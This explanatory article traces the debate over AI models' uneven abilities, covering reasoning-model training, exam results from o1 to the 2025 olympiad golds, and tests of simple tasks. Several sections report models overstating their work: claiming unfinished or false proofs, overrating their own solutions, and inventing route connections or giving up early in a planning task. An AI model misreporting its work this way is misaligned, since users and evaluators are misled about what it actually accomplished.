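# How Reasoning Models and the 2025 Math Olympiad Changed the Debate over AI's Uneven Abilities

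## What jaggedness means and what was disputed before reasoning models

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on them. A model may answer questions that take a person years of study and then fail at something a small child can do. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model's strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from a human's.

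People have drawn opposite conclusions from jaggedness about whether AI systems have general intelligence. The argument intensified between September 2024 and late 2025. AI's best performances improved greatly, first with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and then with two gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students, while researchers kept documenting failures on simple tasks.

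### Science questions and crossing lines

Two tests from 2024 show the pattern. GPQA is a set of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search gives little help. For the other test, described in *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) drew 1,800 pictures of two colored lines, each made of two straight segments, and asked models that accept images whether the lines met zero, one or two times. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives scores on GPQA's "Diamond" set for three of the models they tested.

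| Model | GPQA Diamond | Counting line crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.4% | 43.4% |

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opened her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, with this pair. She said the models cannot count the crossings, while her three-year-old could probably do it within a year. "Cannot" is a little too strong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three pictures in four right. On simplified versions of the other tasks in the set, with more space between the shapes or letters, some models came close to 100%. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) objected to the paper's title and framing as soon as it appeared, and "unreliable" fits the results better than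 "blind".

A model's capability ceiling is the hardest task it can do at least once in several tries. Its reliability floor, which the line pictures measure, is how consistently it gets easy tasks right over repeated runs and small variations. A model that is right three times in four has some of the ability, but a person would still not trust it to read a chart.

### Where the words came from

The image of a jagged edge comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a study that randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a business case chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points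 less likely to reach the correct answer.

The "frontier" was the boundary between those kinds of task, and it was jagged because tasks that looked equally hard to the consultants fell on both sides of it. But the experiment measured people using a model, not the model alone. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants got the business case wrong because they trusted a plausible analysis that missed a clue in the interview notes. Accuracy on the case was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with it, and 60% with both AI and the lesson.

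Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and a founding member of OpenAI, applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves. On July 25, 2024, he posted about "jagged intelligence", his term for the odd fact that the best models could solve complex math problems but still struggled with very easy ones. His example was a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026) in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, pointed to the earlier paper within minutes, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

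### Uneven compared with whom

The scores in the table above look jagged only when compared with human scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet even did better at counting line crossings than at answering the science questions. But nearly everyone can count how many times two lines cross, and few people can answer doctoral-level questions in three sciences.

People's abilities are uneven too. A good chemist may be hopeless at languages, and even averages over large groups have peaks and valleys. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore compares a model with a human population on each task by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. A model counts as smooth if its peaks and valleys match the human ones, or if it is worse than people by the same margin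 on every task. The paper also proposes an index that summarizes the spread in one number.

Whether a score counts as a peak depends on which people the model is compared with. A score of 54% on GPQA is well above what a typical adult would get, but it may not be above what working scientists would get. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100% on the line pictures, which is reasonable for such a simple task, but other "easy" tasks need a measured human baseline before anyone can say how far below it a model falls. Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric" but still compare models with people, because many worries about safety and usability concern the places where the two differ.

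### The skeptic's argument and two replies

A skeptic, in the sense used here, holds that simple failures show language models to lack general intelligence or real reasoning. The argument has two premises:

1. A system with general intelligence is competent at the things most people find easy.
2. Language models fail at some of those things.

It follows that language models do not have general intelligence. The logic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

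Both premises need qualification. If a single lapse were enough to show an absence of thought, optical illusions would disqualify people. The first premise therefore has to mean broad and dependable competence, and the skeptic needs to say how broad and how dependable. The second premise depends on what a failure reveals. In the two smallest open models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined, a simple classifier reading the output of the image-processing part could solve the line task and a similar one about circles with at least 99.47% accuracy. The models had the information, but the language part did not turn it into the right answer. That looks more like a fault in one connection than an absence of thought. Karpathy's 9.11 example is better evidence for the skeptic because it involves no picture.

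Many writers prefer a weaker claim about the direction of progress. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* argued that if new models become much better at math and coding but only slightly better with images, truly general intelligence might still be far away. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* asked whether general intelligence can emerge from language models at all, or whether developers can only tune them for one domain after another. If developers can only tune them this way, a high score in mathematics is little evidence of ability in other domains.

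Optimists, who hold that the failures are temporary or compatible with general intelligence, have two main replies. One is that the first premise relies on a human-centered standard, because what people find easy reflects how human minds came about. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, contrasts brains shaped by the survival of a tribe in the jungle with networks shaped by imitating text, collecting rewards on math puzzles and winning users' votes. Nobody should expect such different processes to make the same tasks easy or hard, and a machine could be highly general while failing at tasks where people never do.

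One weakness of this reply is that machines have made steady progress on several of the skills evolution favored most, including recognizing faces and producing language, as Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness*. If evolution explained which tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, those skills should have taken AI longest to learn. The skeptic can also answer that "general" is a claim about the tasks people care about, in which case a human standard is the right one.

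The other reply accepts the standard but predicts that the failures will not last. Toner, who does not share this confidence, describes several versions of the prediction. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do anything a human remote employee does. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own weak points. Her clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart gives each model a single level, which a jagged model does not have, but the prediction that the failures will end can still be checked.

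Temperament also plays a part. Coey observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. Every model so far has made basic mistakes somewhere, so people who look at the worst case see slow progress in the same releases where others see fast progress. He warns those who judge AI by its worst performance that by the time a very jagged model reaches human level on its weakest task, it will be far above human level on most others.

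### How a reasoning model works

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 gave both camps a new model to argue about. It was the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

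Before reasoning models, as Karpathy recounts, developers built a chatbot in three stages. The model learned to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that human raters liked. Reasoning models add a long fourth stage of training on verifiable rewards, which are given for results a program can check, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests.

OpenAI disclosed little about its method, as CSET noted. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental version called R1-Zero, training went roughly like this:

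1. The model receives a question with a known answer, and an instruction to write out its reasoning first and the answer after it.
2. It makes 16 separate attempts, each of which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.
3. A program marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A further reward goes to attempts that follow the required layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
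4. Each attempt gets a score relative to the other 15: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The model therefore learns only from problems it can already solve some of the time.

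R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer without instruction, and it began to check its work, backtrack, and try other approaches. These habits persisted because attempts with them more often ended in a correct answer.

Extra computing time when answering helps for a related reason. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, and every token it writes becomes part of what it reads next. A longer answer therefore gives it more total calculation and a place to keep intermediate results, where it can find errors before giving a final answer. The extra time can also be used to generate many separate answers and take the most common one, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows o1's accuracy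 on AIME problems rising steadily with the logarithm of thinking time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the thinking time again.

The recipe favors some abilities over others. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero as limited in writing and open-ended question answering. For the released model, the company added ordinary text examples and a second kind of reward, from a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. It used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could teach the model to exploit flaws in the network's predictions. Rule-checked rewards are less prone to this problem, so developers can train on them for much longer. Karpathy concludes that models' abilities "spike" in and around areas where answers can be checked.

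### What each side should have expected

Toner distinguishes three ways a jagged frontier could change. The peaks could grow, the whole frontier could move outward evenly, or the hollows could fill in.

Skeptics who thought that training on checkable problems produces skill at those problems and little more should have expected reasoning models to do far better on olympiad mathematics but keep slipping at simple things. Optimists, who call those slips temporary, should have expected improvement on the simple things too. One early reading of o1, *o1 a technical primer*, held that developers could now trade computing time for better decisions, and that this removed "one of the last hard barriers to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). On that view, a model that can check its own work should make fewer careless mistakes everywhere, including on questions like whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

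An even advance would have partly supported each camp. Simple failures would have become rarer, but the profile of abilities would have looked no more human than before. All three possible results are compatible with the view of optimists who reject the human standard, so none of them could count as evidence for it.

Training on specific tasks complicates the scoring of these predictions. Counting crossings is easy for people, but the answers are also perfectly checkable, because the program that draws the lines can record the correct count. Any laboratory could therefore train a model on millions of such pictures. Karpathy complains that laboratories do much the same with popular benchmarks, building practice problems close to the test until the weak spot disappears. Improvement gained that way is weak evidence of general ability. Support for the "temporary" camp's forecast would have to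 come from improvement on simple tasks that nobody trained for.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, who ran the line-crossing test, made a small early check of this kind. They gave their full set of simple visual tasks to two of the first reasoning models that could take images, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and the open model QVQ-Preview. The longer thinking did not help, and the reasoning models scored 71.59% at best, against 72.75% for ordinary models. The researchers had predicted this because they thought the tasks required seeing rather than reasoning.

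## Hard exams, from o1 to the 2025 Olympiad gold medals

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with results from several exams on which its earlier model GPT-4o had done badly. On the 15 questions of the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o got 12% right on average. According to OpenAI, o1 got 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when it submitted the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. A score of 93% would put it among the top 500 students in the United States. In simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, and GPT-4o the 11th.

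OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond science questions, and o1 beat them. It got 77.3% right on a single attempt, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The gain over GPT-4o was also uneven, at 33 points in physics, about 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology.

Another OpenAI result shows the difference between what a model can do at its best and what it does reliably. A version of o1 with extra programming training was tested on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, it scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for gold. The model could write gold-level programs, but the system could not reliably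 pick them out from among its attempts.

### o3 and the price of a high score

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3. Its most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models' scores had risen only from 0% in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

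ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published the details in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle, or $456,000 for the set of 100. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle to solve them. It has revised the o3 cost estimates as OpenAI's prices became known.

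ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not consider o3 AGI, because the model still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with the larger budget, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the puzzles in a public set. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

OpenAI never released that system. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, tuned for chat and run with less computing power. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it often returned no answer.

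OpenAI's other headline result was on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, and OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark came to light the same day. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing.

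Having the solutions does not mean OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders could not rule that out. Epoch AI later tested the released o3 and got a lower score than OpenAI had. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* lists some likely reasons, including that the problems were selected differently and that the released model used less computing power. The December scores are fair evidence of what o3 could do at great expense, but a poor guide to what a user would get.

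### Proofs in the spring of 2025

A program can mark every exam described so far. Proofs are harder to mark, because every step has to be justified and a correct conclusion earns few marks by itself.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the six proof problems of the 2025 US Math Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one, and two of them marked each solution out of 7 points.

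The best of the 11 models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3 and o3 got 9.1. Seven models got 2 points or fewer, including o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. Only one of the 168 solutions those seven produced earned full marks.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. Petrov and colleagues mention as notable exceptions two attempts at one problem in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. Models were no better at judging finished work. When o3-mini graded its own solutions using the marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave them 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders.

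Some of the errors look like side effects of training on verifiable rewards. Models generalized from patterns in small cases without proving that they always held, which is a good way to find a final answer but doesn't prove it. Many boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. One open model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a problem's conditions, then boxed only the number 2. These habits did little harm to AIME scores, so a model could excel on the AIME and still fail almost completely at the next high school contest up.

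### Two gold medals

Four months later, two experimental systems each wrote complete proofs for the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and missed the sixth. On July 19, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that one of the company's reasoning models had scored 35 of 42 points. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The score was just enough for gold, which 67 of the 630 contestants won, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

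Both systems read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. DeepMind's system also kept to the contest's time limit, unlike its specialized 2024 systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which had solved four problems for 28 points, a silver medal score. In 2024, experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

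IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI did not enter, and had three former IMO medalists grade its proofs instead. In Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's effort, objects that nobody can claim a medal without the IMO's marking guideline, which is not public. OpenAI's score was right at the gold threshold, so losing a single point would have meant silver.

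This matters less than it seems to. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that grading is quick and easy when a proof is clean and complete, but requires judgment when the proof has gaps or unusual arguments. Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could look for gaps.

Their methods are much harder to check. DeepMind disclosed that its system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and that it had trained the model further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. OpenAI disclosed less. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* says the most impressive thing was OpenAI's claim that its model was not specific to the IMO and used only general-purpose techniques. If that is right, the gold medal is better evidence of broad ability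 than a score won by coaching for olympiads. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing power or any human involvement.

### The models people could buy

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on new contests, gave the same IMO problems to models already on sale. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 13.3 points, followed by o3 with 7.0, o4-mini with 6.0 and Grok 4 with 5.0. A bronze medal required 19 points. GPT-5, released after the contest, scored 16.0.

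To get even these scores, each model wrote 32 proofs for every solution it submitted and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. A grader who looked at some of the raw attempts estimated that the scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a more elaborate procedure around the same Gemini model that checked its proofs, and reported correct solutions to five of the six problems. The model, which had averaged 13 points in a simpler setup, could reach 35 in this one. Much of the difference between the medal-winning systems and the ones on sale was therefore the ability to find and recognize a good proof among many bad ones.

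### Did the exam teach anything?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress because the choice of problems was unlucky. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs from 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for the hardest. The table lists his ratings alongside the average points, out of 7, from MathArena's test and from the two experimental systems.

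| Problem | Chen's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, one rated 50, and none in between. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. So the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth, which few students solved, was so hard that missing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. On this argument, the exam could show only that the systems' ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal".

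That is convincing about the limit of what the models could solve, but less convincing as a measure of what was new. Chen rates difficulty for people, and the table shows that his ratings predict the models' scores poorly. Gemini did best on problem 3, which he rated the hardest of the first five, and got 1 point out of 7 on problem 1, which he rated the easiest.

Problem 1 is a good example of jaggedness inside a single exam. It concerns a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, where n is at least 3. The solver has to cover every dot with n straight lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the question is how many of the n lines can be sunny. A short solution goes like this:

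1. There are 3n − 3 dots around the edge of the triangle. A line that does not run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n.
2. If n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is larger than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side. That line is not sunny.
3. Take away that line and the dots on it. What remains is a triangle with n − 1 dots along each side, covered by n − 1 lines, with as many sunny lines as before.
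4. Repeat until there are three dots along each side. That case is small enough to work through by hand, and the answer is that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny. Adding sides back gives the same answer for every larger n.

A person who draws the triangle sees the third step at once. None of the models on sale at the time solved the problem in MathArena's test. Both experimental systems did, but Epoch AI found that they used paragraphs of algebra in place of the third step. It suspects that they lack anything like human spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to work around this. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* had reported the same preference for low-level calculation. Here longer reasoning made up for a weakness that remained, which the score of 7 out of 7 does not show.

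Epoch AI concedes that one thing was new. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and all five of its proofs were free of logical gaps. In the spring, models had claimed to solve nearly every problem but were rarely right. By July, two systems could evidently tell a finished proof from an unfinished one, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognized that it had no correct answer to problem 6. Because no program can reliably grade a proof written in ordinary language, the results also hinted that reasoning models could become dependable outside the most easily checked subjects.

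Emily Riehl, the mathematician who wrote the Scientific American article, thinks the comparison with students is unfair. Models often generate many solutions and submit the best, as if several contestants had worked separately and then chosen one solution to hand in. This counts against the claim that a model matched a teenager under equal conditions. But choosing the right solution also takes skill, which models lacked a few months earlier.

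Still, five proofs from one sitting are a small sample, and all of them concern hard problems. A high exam score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but it doesn't show how reliably the model does simple tasks, such as counting how many times two lines cross.

### From contests to research

Many mathematicians doubted that contest success would carry over to research. Riehl wrote that a research problem can take nine years, compared with nine hours for an olympiad. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by Willison (2025) on the day of DeepMind's announcement, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." He suspected that research required long-term planning and consistency, and that the rewards for it were too unclear and the training data too scarce. He acknowledged that some or all of these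 obstacles might soon be overcome.

In May 2026, the MathArena team reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's US olympiad, up from 30% for the best model the year before. It also scored 74% on questions drawn from new research papers, though those questions had definite final answers. One of the weaknesses from spring 2025 remained. When the team gave models false statements based on recent papers, the models frequently claimed to prove them.

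By autumn AI was producing a lot of new mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Around the same time, AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that this weaker form already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

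The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to a simple estimate, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement.

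An expert chose the direction of this work, and the model did much of the mathematics. In the letter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Litt's doubt about the horizon lasted 16 months. The olympiad result alone could not have shown that he was wrong, because five contest proofs are not evidence about months of sustained work.

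Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

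Lean provides the reliability that models still lacked in May, when they "proved" false statements. On the day of the release, Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

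## Tests of simple tasks, and whether the failures are shrinking

In July 2025, the month of the IMO, Malek, Ge and colleagues from Google DeepMind and Princeton published *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a study of tasks people find easy but tedious, such as counting the words in a paragraph. They wrote programs to generate the tasks, with settings that control how much work a task takes without making any single step harder.

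### Easy but tedious

The table gives scores at some of the settings that take the most work, with 20 problems per setting. Three of the models are reasoning models: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On the counting and travel tasks, a model got credit for a problem if any of its five attempts was right. The logic scores are plain accuracy, and guessing would score 25%.

| Task | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
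|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter in a long paragraph | 100% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Count six different words in a long paragraph | 95% | 35% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| Plan a trip that visits 8 of 20 cities within a budget | 75% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evaluate a logic formula up to 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 17% |

o1 was far ahead on the counting and travel tasks, but reasoning training did not guarantee success. DeepSeek-R1 got the letter count wrong in all 100 of its attempts, and Flash Thinking did worse than the ordinary Flash model at counting six words. o1 had limits too. It evaluated every formula correctly at 4 levels and 73% of them at 8, but came close to guessing at 12. Its word counting also broke down in much longer texts.

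Malek and colleagues suggest several causes for these failures. Small errors add up over many steps. Models also make more mistakes when they have to follow several quantities at once. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% when it had to count one word in a long paragraph, but 35% when it had to count six. Letters are harder to count than words because a model reads tokens, which usually contain several letters. Unfamiliar symbols also lower scores. On a related task, o1's score fell from 75% to 62% when the logic formulas used random 20-character strings instead of single letters.

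The remaining cause is that the models often took shortcuts and guessed. In the travel task, a model would typically try a few routes and answer that no valid trip existed, or invent connections that made its plan work. This is more serious than an ordinary slip such as losing count in a long paragraph, because a model that stops after a few routes has not done the task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

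A month earlier, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had drawn a bolder conclusion from a similar decline. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. The models handled small stacks well, but their accuracy fell to zero at around 10 disks. Giving them the solution method did not prevent the collapse.

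The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It made two serious objections. The models had to write out every move, so the longest solutions could not fit within their output limits. And some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so the test marked models wrong for not solving them. In the reply's test, models that were asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, rather than the moves themselves, wrote one easily. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But Malek and colleagues agree that some of the flaws are real.

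Output limits explain only part of the collapse. If a move takes about 10 tokens, a 10-disk solution needs around 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 Apple allowed. The limit would start to matter at about 13 disks.

A collapse at 10 disks does not show an absence of reasoning, because a small, steady error rate would also produce a sudden collapse when each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the 31 moves for five disks without a mistake in 73% of attempts, but it would almost never complete the 1,023 moves for 10 disks.

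There is still evidence for the decline itself. Malek and colleagues found it in tasks that need only a short answer, such as a few counts or a choice between four options. Neither impossible puzzles nor the length of the written solution can explain those results.

### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues also found failures that tedium cannot explain. They created 97 "unpuzzles" by taking well-known puzzles from the internet and changing a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious.

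One of the original puzzles puts 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Could they all end up the same color? The answer is no:

1. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from two of the colors and adds two to the third.
2. The difference between the numbers of any two colors therefore stays the same or changes by 3.
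3. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two colors would both be at zero, with a difference of 0. That can happen only if their difference was a multiple of 3 at the start.
4. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, so it never happens.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. o1 correctly answered yes but never mentioned this pairing. Instead, it adapted the argument above, found that the argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one must be possible, which does not follow.

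All ten models in this test did worse on the easy versions. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended thinking) | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

The models had evidently memorized the original puzzles. Of o1's 97 unpuzzle answers, 22 were wrong and matched the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. To test this explanation, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting, for example turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. Every model improved, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

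But memorization explains only some of the failures. o1 still missed 41% of the rewritten questions, which should have been just as obvious and no longer resembled a famous puzzle. The reversal disappeared with o3, which scored slightly higher on the unpuzzles (75%) than on the originals (73%) on these 64 items.

Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* describes the same kind of mistake. In one question, a man has to take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river in a boat with room for all three. Two reasoning models gave the usual solution with several crossings. The question belongs to SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions that Salesforce gave to the best OpenAI models available at different times, from GPT-4 to o3-mini. Scores improved by about 30% with reasoning models but stayed well below the maximum.

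Salesforce suggests that reasoning models do better because they can check their work before answering. Its example is the question "Where does Thanksgiving come before Christmas?", which reverses an old riddle whose answer is "in the dictionary". o3-mini detected the change but still answered incorrectly after 34 seconds. On its high setting, it took 49 seconds and correctly answered that Thanksgiving comes first on the calendar.

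SIMPLE defines "easy" loosely. A question qualifies if Salesforce expects at least 10% of high school students to solve it given pen, paper and an hour. Most of the questions are easier than that, but a low score does not always mean that a model fails at tasks everyone can do.

Results on both sets of questions support part of the optimists' forecast. The habit of checking that models learned on math and code partly carried over to riddles and trick questions. But a model that misses a quarter of the unpuzzles is still far from dependable.

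### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 the leading models rarely failed such questions on a single try, so Google DeepMind built a test of whether they ever fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs and a question about how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants.

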